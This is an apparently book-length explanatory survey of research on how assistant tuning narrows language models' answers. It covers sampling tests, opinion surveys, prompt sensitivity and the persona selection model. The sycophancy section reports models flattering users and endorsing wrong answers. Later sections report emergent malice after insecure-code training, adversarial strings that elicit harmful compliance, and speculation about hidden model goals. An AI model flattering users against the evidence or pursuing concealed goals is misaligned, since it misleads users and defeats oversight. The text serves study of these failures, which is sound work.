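If biased raters were the whole explanation, a model tuned only on examples should keep its range of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests this by telling models to choose one option with stated probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It repeats each request in 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1 and measures the total variation distance between the stated and actual shares. The five tasks are a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, an even choice among five numbers, and two uneven choices among five options.

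| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The figures are averages over the five tasks. Mistral's public description of its tuned model mentions training on examples but not rewards based on human preferences, yet this model moved further from the stated shares than Llama did. Raters' preference for familiar text cannot have caused that directly, although the people who write examples may share it.

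The researchers also followed OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer has released a copy from every stage of its training. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321 after tuning on examples. It rose to 0.411 after direct preference optimisation, a method derived from the reward formula that learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, raised it to 0.442.

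Each stage built on the one before, so the figures show when the distance grew but not how much each method would add alone. Still, more than a third of the total increase came from training on examples, before any training on preferences or rewards.

The kind of training seems to matter more than the amount. Qwen 2.5 provides a control, because its developer trained one copy of the base model on trillions of additional tokens, largely computer code, without turning it into an assistant. That copy's distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the tuned assistant's was 0.540.

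The researchers then subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's and added increasing fractions of the difference to the base model, without changing the prompt. For Qwen 2.5, the average distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it. Adding 125 per cent of the difference, which goes beyond the model that Qwen released, raised it to 0.519. The average probability of the favourite option rose from 0.59 to 0.95 over the same range.

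These experiments are strong evidence that assistant training narrows the answers of models of this size. But the base models were not reliable either, and all three failed both uneven choices among five options. The tuned Llama did better than its base on the 70/30 choice, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15. The comparison of families also gave the base models three worked examples before each request, because they do not reliably follow bare instructions, but gave the tuned models none.

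### When tuning changes the favourite

Counting 200 calls leaves some sampling error. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) avoided this error by calculating the full answer distribution. The prompt was "Give me a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive", with an instruction to reply with only the number. For each integer, Ansari multiplied together the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model would stop after the last one. Without the stopping probability, the result for "1" would also include the probability of "17".

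A request for a random number resembles a subjective question with many equally good answers, but with the advantage that everyone knows each number should come up equally often. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. For numbers from 1 to 30, all 15 tuned models were further from an even spread than their bases. The table gives six of the pairs, including those with the largest and smallest changes. The greatest possible distance from an even spread is 0.967.

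| Model | Base distance | Tuned distance | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of 99.96 per cent. Its base model gave 17 slightly less than an even share and slightly favoured 5.

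This is evidence against typicality bias as a complete explanation. Raising probabilities to a power makes the most likely answer more likely but can never replace it, and in 12 of the 15 pairs the most likely number changed. Sharpening the Gemma base model's distribution would have produced more 5s, not a near-certain 17. However, the base models were prompted with two worked examples and the tuned models with a chat format, so a base model's most likely number might have been different with the tuned model's prompt. Developers also usually tune on examples before they use rewards, and that step may already have changed the most likely number.

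Tuning also changed which kinds of numbers the models gave. Base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as random choice would. The median tuned model gave them only 6 per cent as often as random choice would when the range went up to 30, and almost never when it went up to 100. Base models gave the two ends of the range about a third as often as an average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. Odd numbers became more common, but most tuned models clearly preferred them only when the range went up to 100.

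People have similar habits. Ansari cites four pooled psychology studies in which 28.4 per cent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. In 28 of 33 tests of tuned models, 7 was also the most likely answer when the range was 1 to 10. Tuning may teach a model to give answers that look random to people. However, the research on people that Ansari draws on reports nothing similar to the models' avoidance of round numbers.

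The sampling program did not cause the concentration. A top-p cut-off of 0.95 typically changed the distance by 0.035, while tuning changed it by 0.115 to 0.831.

### One choice at a time

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for most of its experiments. When the researchers told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B in all 200. In another test, they told it to choose 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, and it chose 1 every time.

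The instruction affected the answer only by determining which option the model favored. On the 70/30 choice, the logit of A was 14.75 higher than the logit of B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely at a temperature of 1. Without an instruction about shares, the gap was 6.50, so asking for a mixture made the model more one-sided. Producing the 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit was 2.

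When the researchers asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they ruled out 42, the model never gave it, but it gave 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and to choose A if the number was below 0.70. With evenly distributed random numbers, it would have chosen A about 70% of the time. But the model's numbers also fell in a narrow range. Across 200 calls they clustered around 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so it chose A every time.

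The model did far better when it could give several answers at once. Asked for a list of 20 choices with the stated shares, it produced lists with an average distance of 0.03. The lists came out in almost the same order in every call, which would not happen with independent draws. The model had apparently arranged the choices to match the shares, and when asked for a list of one, it gave its usual answer again. Asking for the probabilities as numbers also gave a distance of 0.03, but this is weak evidence because the prompt had already stated them.

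### Describing the spread of opinion

A question from an opinion survey is a better test, because the prompt does not contain the answer. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer, repeat this with many personas and add up the results. The method relies on each call working like an interview with a different member of the public.

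The GPT-4o study used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point scale. The researchers wrote 100 personas from real combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had the model answer each question once as each persona. The average distance from real Americans' responses was 0.46, so nearly half of the probability would have to move to other answers to match them.

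Then they dropped the personas and asked the model once per question what share of the public would choose each option. The average distance fell to 0.22. A separate run with the verbalized sampling prompt gave 0.23, which is not a meaningful difference.

Badly chosen personas do not explain the simulated respondents' poor result. When the researchers matched the personas to the people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48, no better than before. Describing also did better than simulating respondents where the model had poor information. On the 25 questions that the model described worst, its descriptions had a distance of 0.34, against 0.49 for the personas.

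So GPT-4o could report a spread of opinion that its repeated answers did not reproduce. Tuning had not erased the information. However, answering as a persona is a different task from reporting a fact about the American public, and the training text may contain that fact because Pew publishes its results. For a population that nobody has surveyed, there would be no way to check the model's description in advance.

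For projects that need a separate answer from each simulated person, the researchers varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt between calls. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases made almost no difference.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is old, and the paired base and tuned models are small. The same researchers also asked five other assistants for a random number, 200 times each.

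| Model | Most common number from 1 to 100 | Its share of calls | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 gave a much wider range of answers than GPT-4o, and on the 70/30 task it chose the favoured option 77 per cent of the time, close to the 70 per cent requested. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number in every call, so the results for GPT-4o do not apply to every newer model. All five models could still write a list of 20 choices in nearly the right proportions.

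In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard probability distributions. They called each model 1,000 separate times for each distribution and used a statistical test to decide whether the results could have come from it. Ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions, and the other passed on one. When the models wrote 1,000 numbers in a single reply, the best model passed on 40 per cent of the distributions and the typical model on 7 per cent. With so many samples, a model can fail the test while being only moderately wrong.

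They also asked six models to write descriptions of a person in a coat and to spread the coat's colour evenly over seven options. Llama 3.3 chose green 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also chose green most often, at 54 per cent, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B chose red 54 per cent of the time. A user who asked for one description would see nothing odd about a green coat, because the pattern appears only across many descriptions.

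*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in Google's Gemini models. The researchers asked each model to act as a security guard and choose one of four servers, A to D, to inspect, giving each an equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. In 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and almost never A or D. An attacker who learned this could succeed 99.9 per cent of the time by targeting the server inspected least often, compared with 75 per cent against a guard who chose at random.

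They also read the token probabilities of two open models asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning turned off. Qwen3 8B gave one digit a probability of 66 per cent, while its base model gave no digit more than 14 per cent. The two versions of OLMo 3 7B differed in much the same way. These results separately confirm the narrowing that Ansari measured.

### Help from code and written procedures

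An assistant that can run code can use a program to choose at random, but its answers may still not be random. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the models called a standard random-number function, which calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed. The environment that ran the code apparently started with the same seed each time, so every call returned the same number.

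The researchers then told the models to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so and sampled correctly. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line of code that set the seed, and the failures returned. Even with the right code, calls made at almost the same moment could produce certain numbers too often.

Supplying the randomness in the prompt also worked, because the models had trouble producing an unpredictable number, not using one. When the researchers gave Qwen3 models a random number between 0 and 1 and a list of colours, all but the smallest models divided the range into equal parts and picked the colour whose part contained the number. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters could convert the number to a value from a bell curve.

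In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs neither code nor an outside number. An earlier method, String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string and use it to guide its choice, but the strings are predictable too. Qwen3.5 27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters.

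Guo and colleagues therefore had the model write two strings of 16 characters, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. If the character in the first string has the higher code number, the model writes 1, and otherwise it writes 0. It then converts the 16 digits into a number between 0 and 1 and uses that number to make the choice. The method relies on symmetry. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be the higher one, however lopsided that distribution is, so

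$$P(1) = \frac{1 - P(\text{tie})}{2}$$

With few ties, the result is close to a fair coin.

They measured success by the largest gap between the actual and intended cumulative shares, where 0 means an exact match. With 200 samples, a perfect random source would have a gap below about 0.096 in 19 out of 20 tests. The table gives the average gaps for numbers meant to be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

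| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |

The improvement was large, but Claude Opus 4.6 was still clearly off. Most of the remaining error arose because the model wrote both strings in the same reply, so they were not fully independent. In the coat task, a simplified version of the method stopped Qwen3.5 9B from almost never choosing black or white coats, but blue was still about four times as common as brown. The procedure also uses many more tokens than a direct answer.

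All of these methods need somebody to specify how often each answer should appear. Code can choose fairly among *Middlemarch*, *Ulysses* and *Beloved*, but the result reflects the chosen list and percentages and doesn't recover the distribution of answers the model had before tuning.

### Narrowing that developers want

Some narrowing is an improvement. Asked to name the greatest novel, a base model may not answer at all, or it may name a play. Removing these replies narrows the range without losing any defensible answers.

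Developers also want an assistant to have a steady character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the character and conduct the company aims for, says Claude may adapt its tone to the setting but should keep the same underlying values and personality. Someone who asks for advice twice would have good reason to distrust an assistant that was cautious the first time and reckless the second.

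Developers often prefer that the assistant not take sides on contested political questions. The same constitution compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing views. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but it should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published guidelines for model behaviour, similarly calls for a fair description of the significant views on topics where perspectives differ. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI lists five types of bias, one of which is a model presenting political opinions as its own.

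Anthropic also described how it trains for this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). It uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit a list of chosen traits. One trait is answering so that a reader could not identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A balanced reply then has a higher $r$ in the reward formula than a partisan one, so its share of the answers grows.

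After training as an assistant, a model's most common answer to a political question may be a survey of views. In an invented example, a base model answers a contested question with "yes" 55 per cent of the time and "no" 45 per cent. After post-training, the assistant surveys both sides in 94 per cent of runs, says "yes" in 4 per cent and "no" in 2 per cent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, because the assistant has mostly stopped choosing a side, without moving to either one.

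A test that accepts only "yes" or "no" would miss this change. It would either discard most of the replies or force the model to pick a side, which it would rarely do in ordinary use. In this example, "yes" outnumbers "no" by two to one among the few replies that take a side. A researcher would need about 1,000 runs to collect 60 such replies, and their estimated share of "yes" would still have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

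Requests for random numbers or coat colours have no political content, so training an assistant to be reticent about politics cannot explain why its answers to them are narrow. But when an assistant gives the same reply to a political question every time, we can't tell from the repetition alone whether its developer trained it to give that reply or whether the reply is a side effect, like the green coats.

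## How wording, conversation and assumed character shift the answers

An assistant that gives the same answer to a question in every run may give a different answer, just as consistently, when the question is reworded. The model calculates its logits from the exact text it receives, so each prompt has its own distribution of answers. The distributions for "What is the greatest novel ever written?" and "Name the best novel of all time" may be almost identical or very different, and the only way to find out is to test both prompts.

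To report a model's answer to a question, and not just to one prompt, a researcher has to choose a set of prompts that ask it and give each one a weight. If $w_x$ is the weight of prompt $x$, the overall share of answer $a$ is

$$P(a) = \sum_x w_x\, P(a \mid x)$$

Two researchers who choose different prompts can therefore report different shares for the same model without either of them making a mistake.

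### Small changes to the question

Much of the evidence comes from the political compass test, the questionnaire of 62 statements that Feng and colleagues used. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model in ten versions that differed only in the wording of the opening question, for example "What is your opinion" or "What is your view".

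GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed on the left-libertarian side of the test's chart under every wording, but each model's results lay further apart than the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

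Even edits that leave the words the same can change a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested 6 to 20 versions of each World Values Survey question and found that the answer distribution sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with a z. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites an extreme case in which trivial edits changed a model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time. Many edits have a much smaller effect.

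The order of the options also matters. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) submitted 372 sets of random answers to the political compass test's website to work out how it scores them. By their reconstruction, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", regardless of the statements' content, would get a social score of 4.36 on the scale from −10 to 10, which is well on the authoritarian side.

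Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested larger assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the options or changed whether the model had to reply with an option's number or text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. People's answers can also depend on the order of the options, and the comparison with countries doesn't measure how much.

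Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models might reveal without being asked directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism, and five assistants rated 600 of the pairs. The ratings changed clearly on three of the six contrasts when the model had to give its reasons first. They also changed on three contrasts when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers considered these roles too similar to justify different ratings, but a manager and an applicant could reasonably want different things from a letter.

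Translation changes the whole prompt. Debevc and colleagues gave the political compass test to eight models in 14 languages, and changing the language often shifted a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The shifts did not divide simply between languages with a lot of text online and languages with little. They were also small compared with the effect of telling the model which political views to adopt, so the researchers suspect that the models apply much the same political associations in every language. Waight and colleagues found a more systematic difference between languages on questions about China, where the content of Chinese-language text gave a reason to expect one.

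### Variation within and between wordings

Repeating a single prompt measures only part of this variation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers "agree" in 90 per cent of runs with one wording of a contested question and in 30 per cent with another. If the two wordings are weighted equally, the overall share is 60 per cent.

Count "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0. The variance of such an answer is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "agree", so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The law of total variance splits it into a part within wordings and a part between them:

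$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{E}_x\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right]}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_x(p_x)}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

Here $p_x$ is the share of "agree" for wording $x$. The variance within wordings is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The variance between wordings is 0.09, because each share is 0.3 away from the average and 0.3² is 0.09. A researcher who repeats only one wording misses the variance between wordings. A thousand runs of the first wording would give a precise estimate of 90 per cent, which is 30 points above the average across the two wordings.

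More runs reduce the sampling error described earlier, but only more wordings reduce the error from the choice of wording. Suppose a researcher can do 100 runs in total and draws wordings at random from a large set with the same two variances. With $W$ wordings and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated share is $0.09/W + 0.15/(WR)$.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the overall share |
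|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers to the same wording more consistent, but it can widen the gap between its answers to different wordings. The next table applies four temperature settings to the example's 90 and 30 per cent, assuming that "agree" and "disagree" are single tokens.

| Setting | "Agree", first wording | "Agree", second wording | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
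|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| $T$ = 0.5 | 99% | 16% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| $T$ = 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| $T$ = 2 | 75% | 40% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The total hardly changes. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer every time one wording is repeated, so the inconsistency shows only when someone tries both wordings.

Debevc and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 3, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each model at each level of numerical precision, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, introductory text, option order and answer labels. They read the probabilities of the four answer labels instead of counting answers over repeated runs.

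For the four largest models, total variation stayed roughly flat as the temperature rose from 0 to 2, but at low temperatures more of it came from differences between prompts. This shift was strong in the Qwen models. The Gemma models changed little, probably because their probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. The researchers warn that greedy decoding can make a model look more stable than it is.

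Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero, as did Khan and colleagues in most of their tests. If changing "thoughts" to "view" lowers the probability of "agree" from 51 to 49 per cent, greedy decoding switches the answer from always "agree" to always "disagree". GPT-3.5's 23 contradictions are real differences in what a user would see at that setting, but they don't show that its probabilities moved far.

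### Whether forced choices create the instability

Few people ask a chatbot to choose between four levels of agreement, and a critic could argue that this artificial format causes the instability. On this view, an assistant that usually gives a balanced overview has to pick a side, and trivial details determine which one because nothing else does.

When Röttger and colleagues listed four answer options without requiring models to choose one, none of the ten models they tested gave a usable answer to every statement. Three of the four GPT models never gave one, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, did so 76 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides. Many earlier studies had instructed models to pick an option, and Röttger and colleagues found that the wording of this instruction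 also affected whether models complied. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but mostly stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale that required a preference, it again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. Their method differs from the original one, which calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another. But the result shows that a ranking can come from a format that rules out the model's most common answer.

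Röttger and colleagues tested whether answers are stable in free text, as they would be if the format alone caused the variation. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write about each statement in, for example, a blog post or a newspaper opinion piece. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels almost perfectly.

| Statements out of 62 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
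|---|---|---|
| Agreed in one multiple-choice wording, disagreed in another | 23 | 14 |
| Agreed in one free-text wording, disagreed in another | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |

Free text reduced the number of contradictions, but many remained. The reduction is hard to interpret because both models tended to disagree with statements in free text, and a model that disagrees with everything never contradicts itself. But the free-text test was also harder in one respect, because a blog post and a podcast differ more than "opinion" and "view" do. It removed the four options but still told the models to take a clear stance.

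The newer study, by Debevc and colleagues, found similar results in an English-only test that let each model write a reply before choosing one of the four options. For the two smallest Gemma models, economic scores varied more across prompts than in the direct test. When Qwen models reasoned before replying, their scores varied less, especially on the social scale, where the typical standard deviation fell by 44 per cent. Reasoning also moved the average economic score 0.33 points to the left. Part of the difference may be due to the reasoning mode's different sampling settings.

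Research on other questionnaires is divided. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options and another in which multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent. Requiring an assistant to pick from fixed options can create an opinion it would not otherwise express. But free-text answers also contradict each other, so the forced format isn't the only source of instability.

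### When the user has an opinion

A prompt can also contain the user's own view, as in "I think *Beloved* is the greatest novel ever written. Do you agree?" Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user appears to want.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) measured this shift with posts from two Reddit forums, one where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and another where they defend opinions they consider unpopular. Each of seven models first judged a post independently, and the researchers then compared that judgement with the model's reply to the person who wrote the post.

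In the first forum, every model's most common change was from blaming the writer to clearing them. Claude made this change least often, at 27.7 per cent, and never changed in the other direction. In the second forum, Llama moved to partial agreement in 46.8 per cent of the cases where it had disagreed, and to full agreement in 39.5 per cent of those where it had partly agreed. GPT-5 stopped taking a position in 17.6 per cent of the cases where it had disagreed and in 23.5 per cent of those where it had partly agreed.

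These figures compare two kinds of writing, a verdict and a reply to a person. A human adviser might judge a friend harshly in private and still speak gently to them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related distinction between substantive sycophancy, in which the judgement changes, and social sycophancy, in which it need not. The shift from blaming the writer to clearing them looks substantive, but some shifts from disagreement to partial agreement may be politeness.

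The effect is easier to measure on questions with right answers, because agreeing with a user's wrong opinion is then clearly an error. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the models endorsed a wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time, on average, when the user had stated it as an opinion. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made a difference of at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. The models therefore seem to have responded to the opinion itself and hardly at all to the user's claimed expertise. The effect could be stronger on subjective questions, which have no correct answer to counter the user's opinion, but this experiment did not test that.

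*SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions, and also more sycophantic when the user wrote in the first person. A user who wants an answer less affected by their own view can ask "How good is *Beloved*?" instead of saying that it is the best.

### Earlier turns and hidden text

An opinion the user gave several messages earlier can affect the model's answer, and so can repeated objections. If a user rejects *Middlemarch* twice and the model then names *Beloved*, the third answer is a response to a prompt that includes both rejections, so it is weak evidence of what the model would have answered at the start.

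Products may also add text that the user doesn't see. This can include the stored memories described earlier, passages from web pages, and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation. In a system prompt, they might describe the assistant as cautious and formal, or tell it to recommend books from one shop.

Search results can change the prompt a model receives even when the user types the same words each time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model names *Ulysses* 70 per cent of the time when the search finds an article that praises it, and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If the search finds the article in half of the runs, the user sees *Ulysses* 50 per cent of the time, though neither version of the prompt produces that rate.

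A model's memory of earlier conversations can reveal a user's politics even if the user never states them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants rated how closely explanations of ten US political topics, such as immigration and taxes, matched their own views. Models also tried to infer the participants' politics from earlier interactions, and the participants judged the results. The paper found that context from earlier interactions often increased sycophancy. Two people who ask the same neutral question can therefore get answers that lean in different directions without being able to see why.

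### A sum over characters

A single explanation fits many of these effects. The training text contains the words of many people and fictional characters, and predicting it well requires estimating who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. The prompt gives clues about the speaker, and the answer depends on which speakers those clues make likely.

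In this account, the probability of an answer is a sum over characters:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

This has the same form as the earlier sum over chains of reasoning, with a character $c$ in place of each chain. The table shows an invented example with two characters.

| Character | Probability given the prompt | *Middlemarch* | *Ulysses* | *Beloved* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
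| Scholar of Victorian fiction | 2/3 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Admirer of experimental fiction | 1/3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Both together | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The share for *Middlemarch* is 2/3 × 80 plus 1/3 × 20, or 60 per cent. If the user mentions a seminar on experimental fiction before asking, and this swaps the probabilities of the two characters without changing their tastes, the split becomes 40/45/15 and *Ulysses* becomes the most likely answer.

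The model's reply is also evidence about the character. If the model names *Ulysses* in reply to the original prompt, the probability of the admirer of experimental fiction rises from 1/3 to 2/3, because that character accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points for *Ulysses*. The rest of the conversation will then tend to fit that character. This would explain how a model can keep the same tastes throughout a conversation but show different ones in a new conversation.

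However, a spread of answers to a single prompt is no evidence for this account, because a single undecided character who chose the three novels 60%, 30% and 10% of the time would produce the same distribution. Answers to several different questions that change together would be better evidence, since they would do so if the prompt had changed the likely speaker.

Debevc and colleagues observed similar changes when they named the character outright. Without a persona, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an economic score of −2.73. The score rose to 6.94 when the prompt described a supporter of free markets and fell to −7.42 when it described a Marxist. Larger models followed such descriptions better than small ones. When the prompt described an authoritarian left-winger, the models moved left on economic questions but generally did not move towards authoritarian answers on social ones.

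Khan and colleagues had less success with nationality. They told assistants to answer as people from 15 countries would, and compared the replies with real survey results. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt with examples chosen by an optimising program reduced this only to 1.94 times. Naming a character changes the answers, but doesn't guarantee that they resemble those of the people it describes.

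### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, published a version of this account for modern assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a user of Claude deals mainly with that character, much as a reader of a novel deals with its characters rather than its author.

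In 2022, Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of different speakers. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is better understood as playing roles than as a single person. Röttger and colleagues drew on this work to interpret their results, suggesting that the models they tested fell between a single stable character and an unlimited mixture of characters, because some opinions stayed the same under every change of wording and others did not.

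The persona selection model makes a prediction about training. If developers train a model to give reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the characters most likely to say $y$ should gain probability, along with all their other traits. In its strictest form this is the same updating as in the *Ulysses* example:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure computer code also expressed a wish to harm people. A programmer who plants security holes without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training would make a malicious character more probable. When the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, since a helpful programmer might also write it if asked. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, said that the United States had 38 states, as if it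 were writing in the nineteenth century.

One study of the calculations inside models found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates Assistant-like characters from others. The same direction exists in the base model, where it corresponds to helpful, professional people. Some conversations, especially emotional ones, moved the activity away from the Assistant end, and the replies became less like those of an assistant. This may be one way earlier turns influence later answers.

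Most of these results were known before the persona selection model had a name, and an account based on character can be made to fit many outcomes. If training on insecure code had produced no ill will, a defender of the account could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. *Story Imprinting* (2026) is a more direct test. Researchers trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters, with no direct information about the Assistant, and the Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled.

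The account explains the effect of option order less well. Putting "strongly agree" first gives no information about who is speaking, so it should not make one character more likely than another. Marks and colleagues discuss similar difficulties, such as meaningless strings of text that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that these strings disrupt the simulation without changing the character, as a drunk author might write a character badly. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute, because any failure to behave like a character can count as a fault in the simulation.

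Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the language model might have no goals of its own and only run the simulation, like an operating system. At the other, it might have goals that no character shares and play the Assistant to serve them. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters. For example, training a model to keep people talking could produce one that changes character whenever a user loses interest, even though none of the characters wants to prolong the conversation.

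One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than what a model writes as the Assistant. In a user's message, a coin flip decided whether the user would ask for the answer to a harmless probability problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 then continued the user's message from the point where the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task, while the base model typically gave about 50 per cent to each.

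If the Assistant is just one character among many, its preferences should not affect how a coin lands in someone else's message. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) repeated the test on other models and found a link between the Assistant's preferences and the coin's bias in all six of its comparisons with tuned models. The tasks the Assistant preferred most strongly also tended to bias the coin the most. Marks and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

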